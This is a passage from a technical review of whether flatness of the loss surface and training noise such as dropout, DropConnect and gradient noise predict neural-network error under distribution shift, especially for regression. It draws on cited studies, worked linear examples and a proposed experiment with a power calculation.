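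*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports moderate to strong correlations between sharpness and error on five of six test sets from unfamiliar sources. This is the clearest evidence that flatter networks have lower error under shift, but the correlations pool networks trained with SAM and with Adam. The SAM networks were generally less sharp and also did better on several test sets, so a difference between the two methods could produce much of the correlation.

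### Flatness when a correlation breaks

Kim and colleagues studied subpopulation shift, in which some groups are rare in training but matter when the network is used. In their Waterbirds task, for example, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so a network that relies on the background misclassifies the exceptions. They measured success by accuracy on the worst group.

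Group-robust training addresses this directly by giving most weight to the group with the highest loss. Kim and colleagues' method, ASGDRO, adds ASAM's displacement of the weights, so that the network must also keep every group's loss low at nearby weights.

| Training | Coloured digits (%) | Waterbirds (%) | Faces (%) | Online comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
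| ASAM | 34.1 | 72.4 | 46.5 | 58.9 |
| Group-robust | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| ASGDRO | 74.2 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 71.8 |

With ASAM alone, performance on the worst group remained far below that on the other groups, and on faces it was slightly worse than with ordinary training. Group-robust training supplied most of the improvement, and the displacement added 0.8 to 5.6 points. Some of that gain may reflect differences in set-up, because Kim and colleagues took the figures for ordinary and group-robust training from earlier work.

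An earlier version of the paper reports the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for the Waterbirds networks as 2,265 with ordinary training, 2,624 with ASAM, 353 with group-robust training and 279 with ASGDRO. The two flatter networks did much better on the worst group, but group-robust training has no flatness term. Cross-entropy has high curvature on examples the classifier is unsure about, so group-robust training probably reached a flatter minimum because it fitted the rare groups better. ASAM, which is designed to find flat minima, produced the sharpest network but still did better on the worst group than ordinary training.

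Kim and colleagues argue that flatness makes a network use several reliable features instead of one. They tested this on digits with a reliable colour, a reliable shape and a box whose position predicted the class only in training. When they removed the colour and reversed the relation between box and class, accuracy was 34.6% after ordinary training, 34.8% with ASAM, 57.5% with group-robust training and 66.6% with ASGDRO, which combines group-robust training with a search for flat minima. Seeking flatness helped only when combined with a method that discouraged use of the box.

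They also prove that, for squared error in a linear model, their method gives p features the same weight if the features are equally reliable and always equal to 1. Suppose two such features must produce an output of 4. The weights (4, 0) give a squared error of 16 if the first feature disappears and 0 if the second does, while (2, 2) gives 4 in either case. Spreading the weight halves the average error. But the theorem assumes that every feature is reliable. If the second feature is a shortcut that stops working, (4, 0) is the better choice.

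### From classifiers to squared error

The classifier results do not justify choosing a network for shifted data by its curvature alone. Correlations are positive in some groups, but they weaken or change sign depending on the measure, the training method and the test set. Newer measures may do better. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports a stronger correlation than older measures over 1,152 models, but with the in-distribution gap. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. Neither result is enough to show that these measures predict error on shifted data, because success on ordinary test images carried over poorly to shifted ones in Nakai and colleagues' experiments.

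None of these correlations comes from a regression task with a distribution shift. Some of the problems should be milder under squared error, because its curvature with respect to the output does not depend on confidence. The columns with normalised outputs are therefore probably the better guide to regression. They contain fewer strongly negative values, but they still differ in sign. Other problems should be just as severe in regression. The 2/α limit still applies, so the learning rate can still create a correlation between curvature and error.

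Distribution shift also affects regression differently from classification. A classifier is right as long as its output stays on the correct side of a boundary, while squared error grows as the output moves away from the target. Flatness could therefore affect a regression network's error even where it has no effect on a classifier's accuracy.

Andriushchenko and colleagues studied one squared-error case, but only in-distribution. They trained 200 linear networks, in which the coefficient of input i is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, on a task with 200 inputs, 90% of which did not matter. An average-case measure, scaled to equal the sum of the |βᵢ|, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. The worst-case version measures the largest |βᵢ|, which is more useful when every input matters. The two versions could rank the trained networks in opposite orders, so a measure that works for one target can fail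 for another. Both formulas are approximate here because they assume uncorrelated inputs, which is impossible with fewer examples than inputs.

The same kind of network with two inputs shows that the type of shift also matters. In the earlier example, the two inputs are always equal in training, each with a mean square of 1, and the target is 4x₁. Every function (4 − t)x₁ + tx₂ fits the training data perfectly. As t goes from 0 to 2, weight-relative curvature, which is 2((4 − t)² + t²), falls from 32 to 16.

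| Shift | Mean squared error | Rank correlation with weight-relative curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of variance η² on each input | η²((4 − t)² + t²) | 1 |
| Inputs become independent, with mean zero | 2t² | −1 |
| Inputs leave the training range but stay equal | 0 | Undefined, because all errors are equal |

The flattest function has the lowest error under input noise but the highest when the correlation breaks. Plain curvature cannot rank these functions because it equals 8 at the flattest weights for every function.

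## What noise does to shifted error in small regression networks

Training noise can favour one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Whether this helps under distribution shift depends on facts that are not in the training data. This can be seen in a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. As in the earlier example, the two inputs were always equal in training, with a mean square of 1, but the target is now their common value. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Plain curvature is the average of x₁² + x₂², which is 2 for any weights, so all these solutions are equally flat by that measure.

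With dropout on the inputs, and σ² = p/(1−p) as before, the average loss is

½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (σ²/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

When dropout is weak, the minimum is close to (½, ½). With weights (½, ½), the model predicts 1 for the input (2, 0), which breaks the correlation between the inputs. This prediction is right if the target is the average of the two inputs, but off by 1 if the target is x₁. The weights (1, 0) predict 2, which is right if the target is x₁ and off by 1 if it is the average. Both targets produce the same training data, so the loss surface can't be used to distinguish them.

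More generally, let the true relation be tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂. The error at (2, 0) is 2|w₁ − t|. If every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the mean squared error is ⅓ for (½, ½) and 4/3 for (1, 0). An even split is therefore a sensible default for someone who has no idea which input matters, but not for someone who knows that heating demand depends on temperature and hardly at all on day length.

The four kinds of training noise treat this model differently. The table follows a network that starts at (1, 0), a perfect fit.

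| Training noise | What happens to w₁ − w₂ | Prediction at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 1 | 2 |
| Weak dropout on the inputs | Shrinks to 0 | About 1 |
| Weak DropConnect | Shrinks to 0, because dropping a weight here is the same as dropping its input | About 1 |
| Weight noise | Stays at 1, because both weights always get the same update | About 2 |
| Gradient noise | Wanders at random | 2 on average, with a growing spread |

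Gradient noise increases shifted error the most. With a step size of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the prediction at (2, 0) has a variance of about 2 after 10,000 steps. The mean squared error on data from the training distribution does not reflect this increase. It stays near 0.0006 because the gradient keeps correcting w₁ + w₂ but never corrects w₁ − w₂.

The effect of dropout also depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves both weights equally and reaches (½, ½) without noise, so weak dropout would change almost nothing. Strong dropout also shrinks the prediction. At a drop probability of 50%, the minimum is at weights (⅓, ⅓), which predict only two thirds of the target on the training data and ⅔ at the input (2, 0).

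### Five regression data sets

Ferianc and colleagues ran the broadest test on real regression data. They used five standard data sets: building energy needs, Boston house prices, wine quality, yacht hull drag and concrete strength. Their networks had four hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, or about 31,000 weights, so they were deeper than the main case but still small.

They first tuned the step size and weight decay without noise. With those settings fixed, they ran 50 trials to tune each kind of noise, chose the trial with the lowest loss on held-out data from the training distribution, and trained a network with its settings on each of three random seeds. They applied dropout, DropConnect and weight noise to every layer except the last, and gradient noise to all the weights.

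The table gives the mean squared error, in-distribution first and shifted second. The targets have a variance of about 1, so always predicting their mean would give an error of about 1.

| Training noise | Energy | Boston | Wine | Yacht | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 29.4 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Dropout | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 17.0 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
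| DropConnect | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 29.5 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Weight noise | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 29.5 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Gradient noise | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 28.3 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Noise on the inputs | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 29.4 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

On Energy and Concrete, noise made almost no difference. This may be poor evidence about the effect of noise, because the search could select noise so weak that it hardly changed training. On Boston, gradient noise roughly doubled both errors, though its results varied a lot between seeds.

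Yacht is the only data set on which all four kinds of training noise clearly lowered the average shifted error. Weight noise lowered it most, from 0.16 without noise to 0.06. Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.05 over three runs, so the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. With so few runs, that falls just short of the usual 5% threshold, and it is the best of several comparisons, which weakens the evidence further.

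The Yacht results, from only three seeds, tentatively suggest that noise can lower shifted error in two ways. Gradient noise lowered in-distribution error by 0.06 and shifted error by 0.07, so nearly all of its gain under shift could come from a better overall fit. DropConnect lowered in-distribution error by only 0.02 but shifted error by 0.09, which may mean it made the network less sensitive to the change in the inputs. This difference would follow from the smoothing view, since DropConnect has an explicit penalty and gradient noise has none.

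### How large the shifts were

Ferianc and colleagues altered the test inputs in five ways, each at five strengths. They added normal or uniform random numbers, multiplied the inputs by normal or uniform random factors, or set some inputs to zero. These changes mostly corrupt the inputs, and none of them tests a planned extrapolation or breaks one chosen correlation.

The shifts were also very small. To keep the original targets valid, each data set's shifts were scaled down until a predictor that copies the target of the nearest original example had a mean squared error below 0.01. After this scaling, the strongest added noise was about 0.9% of the size of the inputs for Boston and Yacht, 0.5% for Energy, 0.2% for Concrete and 0.05% for Wine. The highest chance of setting an input to zero was about 1.8% for Boston and Yacht and 0.1% for Wine.

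It is therefore unsurprising that shifted error on Concrete equals in-distribution error to two decimal places. The Wine result is harder to explain, because the smallest shifts produced errors about a hundred times the in-distribution error. One possible cause is that inputs were zeroed before they were standardised, which would make the Wine result a test of extreme extrapolation. The density of wine stays close to 1 and varies by only a few thousandths, so a density of zero would lie hundreds of standard deviations outside the training range, and even a few such cases could dominate the average.

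There is only weak evidence that dropout helps on Wine. Shifted error was 17.0 with dropout and 29.4 without noise, but the standard deviations were 13.9 and 25.7. When Ferianc and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on Boston, dropout did worse than no noise, with a shifted error of 42.2 against 37.2. Gradient noise did far worse in that test, with an average in-distribution error of 311 and a shifted error of 1,858.

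When a fifth hidden layer was added and the four-layer settings were reused, the average shifted error on the Yacht dataset was 0.59 without noise and between 0.06 and 0.10 with each of the four kinds of training noise. The standard deviation without noise was 0.72, which is what two good runs and one failed run would give. In-distribution error shows the same pattern. Noise may therefore have prevented a training failure, which is useful but different from protecting a trained network against shift.

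### Whether in-distribution error is a guide

We wouldn't need curvature to choose between training methods if the one with the lowest in-distribution error also had the lowest shifted error. Ferianc and colleagues ranked their methods by each error and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. It was 0.667 on Energy, 0.923 on Boston, −0.564 on Wine, 0.641 on Yacht and 0.872 on Concrete, averaging 0.508.

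These figures are less informative than they look. Each ranking covers thirteen methods, including no noise and four combinations of noises. On Energy, every method in the table has an in-distribution error of 0.04, so the ranking depends on differences too small to matter. The high correlations were also almost guaranteed, because a shift that changes the inputs by a fraction of a percent leaves the test nearly unchanged. On Wine, where the shifted errors were very different, the correlation was negative, but the spread between seeds was nearly as large as the errors themselves.

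The choice of noise settings complicates matters further, because it did not depend on squared error. The networks had a second output, v, for the variance of the prediction, and their loss for a predicted mean μ was, up to a constant,

½ ln v + (y − μ)²/(2v)

A network can lower this loss by estimating its uncertainty more accurately, without predicting the mean any better. On Boston, dropout lowered this loss under shift from 0.04 to −0.59 but raised squared error under shift from 0.15 to 0.18, so someone who cares only about squared error would not choose it there. Using rankings that combine the two measures, Ferianc and colleagues found that DropConnect, dropout and input noise were the best methods under shift.

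With this loss, curvature also depends on the network's confidence, which it doesn't with plain squared error. The second derivative with respect to μ is 1/v, which is 100 at v = 0.01 and 10 at v = 0.1. Two networks with the same predicted means can therefore differ tenfold in this part of the curvature. Overconfidence makes a regression network trained with this loss look sharp, whereas it makes a classifier look flat on the training examples it gets right.

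### The valley plots for Yacht

Ferianc and colleagues also plotted error over a two-dimensional slice through the weights. They concluded that no type of noise drastically changed the landscape, though some types made the path of training smoother or broader. Their descriptions of the plots differ by noise type for Yacht, the dataset where shifted error also differed, so the two can be compared.

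| Training noise | Valley, compared with no noise | Shifted error on Yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Training ended in a narrow valley | 0.09 |
| DropConnect | Wider | 0.07 |
| Weight noise | No change | 0.06 |
| Gradient noise | Wider | 0.09 |
| Noise on the inputs | Wider | 0.09 |

The width of the minimum shows no clear relation to shifted error. Weight noise had the lowest shifted error, although its plot looked unchanged, and dropout did as well with a narrow minimum as gradient noise did with a wide one. This is the closest thing to a test of both steps of the common explanation on small regression networks, and it does not support that explanation.

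This is weak evidence against it, however, because the plots show error on test data instead of the training loss, and the descriptions are visual impressions. The choice of directions also favours gradient noise, because the slices follow the two main directions in which the weights moved during training. Gradient noise makes the weights wander along flat directions, so these slices are likely to include them and look wide, even if the steep directions are as steep as before.

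### Regression on corrupted images

Two further regression tasks had larger shifts but used ResNets, which are much larger image networks. In one, the network predicted how far a photograph had been rotated, between 0 and 90 degrees. The shifted photographs had blur, snow, fog and other corruptions. Shifted error was 0.13 without noise, a typical error of about 16 degrees. It was 0.11 with gradient noise, 0.12 with DropConnect, 0.14 with dropout and 0.15 with weight noise.

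Weight noise, the best method on Yacht, was the worst of the four here. None of the four came close to AugMix, which trains on randomly altered and blended versions of each photograph and reduced shifted error to 0.07, or about 12 degrees. AugMix shows the network how a photograph can change without changing the answer. Gaussian input noise, which does not resemble blur or fog, gave an error of 0.14. In the other task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, no type of noise lowered shifted error below the 0.04 reached without noise.

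### How dropout depends on width

Dropout's explicit penalty pushes hidden units to contribute evenly to the output, but it is weaker in wide networks. If n hidden units contribute equally to an output of 1, the penalty at a drop probability of 50% is 1/(2n), which is 0.01 for 50 units and 0.0001 for 5,000.

*Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* works out what remains as the width grows. It separates dropout into three effects:

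- **Noise in the output.** Dropping units changes the prediction at each step.
- **Random updates.** A dropped unit is not updated at that step, and the others take larger steps.
- **The penalty.** This arises because the same random factors affect both the prediction and the updates.

In the infinite-width limit, over a fixed training time, the penalty remains only if the step size shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Such steps are too small to be practical in large networks. With ordinary steps and a fixed drop probability, dropout becomes equivalent to computing the gradient with the whole network and then skipping the updates of randomly chosen units.

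Skipping updates at random cannot favor one perfect fit over another, because every update is zero at a perfect fit. In a wide network, dropout on the hidden units may therefore have little effect on which function training reaches within the valley of perfect fits, and little effect on shifted error through that route. With only fifty or a hundred hidden units, the dropout penalty is large enough to matter, so a result from a small network may not carry over to a large one. The strength of dropout on the inputs depends instead on how many inputs contribute to the prediction.

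Skipping can still change the path to the valley. The paper argues that skipping lets some units take larger steps than the curvature of the loss would normally allow, as long as the average step stays small enough. In a classification test with 4,000 hidden units and two classes of MNIST digits, random skipping alone did almost as well as ordinary dropout, which suggests that the larger steps can be useful. Noise in the output did not help, and sometimes hurt, unless the same factors also controlled the updates.

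### Dropout and collapsed features

Strong dropout can also remove information that a regression network needs. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the forces at a simulated robot's joints. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the features, which is the number of independent ways the values entering the last layer vary, and compared it with the intrinsic dimension of the targets.

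One set of experiments varied dropout from 0 to 0.8, without weight decay, on three robots with 3, 6 and 8 joint forces to predict. Mild dropout, of 1% or less, raised the dimension of the features and kept them from collapsing. Test error rose when the features had a lower dimension than the targets. With 1,000 training examples, test error tended to be lowest when the features and targets had about the same dimension. With 20,000 examples, networks whose features had a much higher dimension than the targets did best.

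Their theory covers weight decay, in a simplified model where training can choose the features freely. If c is the product of the penalties on the last layer's weights and on the features, the fitted values in a direction where the targets have variance λ shrink by the factor

1 − √(c/λ)

and vanish once c reaches λ. With c = 0.01, a direction of variance 1 keeps 90% of its size, one of variance 0.04 keeps half, and one of variance 0.01 disappears. Regularisation therefore removes the smallest patterns in the targets first, whether or not they matter.

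This adds a caution to Zhang and Xu's finding that dropout gathers hidden units along a few directions. Their target came from a network with two hidden units, so a few directions were enough, but a robot with eight joints needs more. A network with a single output is less prone to this problem because one varying feature can be enough to fit its target, but it may still lose information it would need under shift. For example, if its features depend only on x₁ + x₂, the last layer cannot respond to x₁ and x₂ separately when they stop varying together.

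Dong and colleagues report a result relevant to distribution shift, though it involves weight decay and image inputs. They trained controllers to imitate an expert's recorded actions, then had the controllers run a simulated cheetah. A controller's mistakes lead it into situations the expert never encountered, so its inputs differ from the training data. Performance was best when the features and targets had about the same dimension. In-distribution error was a poor predictor of performance, since small differences in squared error on held-out recordings could accompany large differences in performance.

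### Outside the training range

Extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the hidden units, which training noise does not change. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network with one input and S-shaped units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. With one hidden layer, this happens because each unit levels off in both directions, so their sum does too. The curve levels off with or without training noise, though noise can change which constant it approaches and how soon.

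They trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units, on simple functions and tested them beyond the training range. On a sine wave the mean squared error was 1.172, worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would have given an error of at most 1. On the hyperbolic tangent, which itself levels off, the same kind of network had an error of only 0.0018. As in the two-input example, the network's behavior outside its training range helped or hurt depending on whether it matched the true function.

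Combining subnetworks of different depths lowered the error on the sine wave to 0.082 but raised it on the hyperbolic tangent to 0.0076. On electricity data, it lowered the error from 15.0 to 11.5 in the shortest test window and from 12.2 to 12.0 in the longest. Dakhmouche and Gorji did not test training noise, but the improvement on the sine wave shows how much the architecture alone can affect error.

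With one input, a ReLU network's output continues in straight lines rather than levelling off, and it bends wherever another unit switches on or off. Some of these bends have no effect on curvature. Suppose that the training inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that one hidden unit contributes a·ReLU(x − 2). This unit is off for every training example, so it adds nothing to the training loss, plain curvature, weight-relative curvature or dropout's penalty. At x = 3, however, it adds a to the prediction. Two networks can therefore match on all these measures and differ by any amount at x = 3.

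A unit such as a·ReLU(x − 2), which is inactive across the training range, keeps its starting weights when the network is trained without noise or with dropout. Weak weight noise almost never activates it. Gradient noise makes its weights drift randomly, so the bend it adds outside the training range tends to grow. DropConnect can shrink the bend if it also drops constant terms. Setting the constant −2 to zero turns the unit into a·ReLU(x), which is active on half the training range. If the inputs are spread evenly and the rest of the network fits perfectly, this raises the loss by a²/12, so training with DropConnect pushes a towards zero. This shrinks the bend without lowering either curvature.

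### An experiment that would test both steps

None of these studies measured both curvature and shifted error in the same regression networks while changing only the noise. An experiment to do this could train networks with two strongly correlated inputs and fifty hidden ReLU units on twenty examples. It could test each kind of noise at several strengths, using the same set of random starting weights and the same step size throughout.

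All the networks need the same training loss, but stopping each run at a fixed value may not work, since strong dropout can keep the loss above that value. Ending every run with a period of noise-free training is better. In the linear example, this moves the weights from (⅓, ⅓) straight to (½, ½), which removes the shrinkage caused by strong dropout but keeps the tendency toward an even split.

After measuring both curvatures with the noise off, the experimenter can use function-preserving rescalings as a control at no extra cost. Let A be the part of a unit's plain curvature that comes from its outgoing weight and B the part that comes from its incoming weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weight by c changes their sum to

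c²A + B/c²

which is lowest, at 2√(AB), when c⁴ = B/A. Adding these minimum values over all active units gives the plain curvature of the function at its flattest scaling. If shifted error follows ordinary plain curvature but not this adjusted value, the scaling of the weights must be standing in for something else, such as the strength of the noise.

The experimenter should test each network on all three kinds of shift: corrupted inputs, inputs outside the training range and a broken correlation. For the broken correlation, the experimenter can score the same networks against several true relations that agree on the training data. In the linear model, as w₁ increases from ½ to 1, weight-relative curvature rises. The error at (2, 0) also rises if the truth is the average of the inputs, but falls if the truth is x₁. The correlation between curvature and error is therefore +1 in the first case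 and −1 in the second, even though the networks are the same. A test with only one true relation could support either side, depending on which relation the experimenter chose.

Studies should also record the average squared gradient with respect to the inputs, because the smoothing view predicts that it will track error on corrupted inputs more closely than curvature does. They should compute correlations within each kind of noise, because pooling different kinds can reverse the correlations. Preferably, they should also compute them within each noise strength, since stronger noise could change curvature and shifted error through separate mechanisms.

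This determines the number of runs. To detect a correlation r with 80% power at the 5% level, an experiment needs about

3 + (2.8/artanh r)²

runs, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That is about 29 runs for a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 for 0.3, compared with the three seeds per method in the tests by Ferianc and colleagues. Four kinds of noise at five strengths, with 85 runs each and another 85 without noise, come to 1,785 runs.

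Four kinds of noise, two curvatures and three shifts give 24 correlations at each noise strength, and about one would pass the 5% level by chance. Dividing the threshold by 24 guards against this, but it raises the number of runs needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 to about 165 for each kind and strength of noise.
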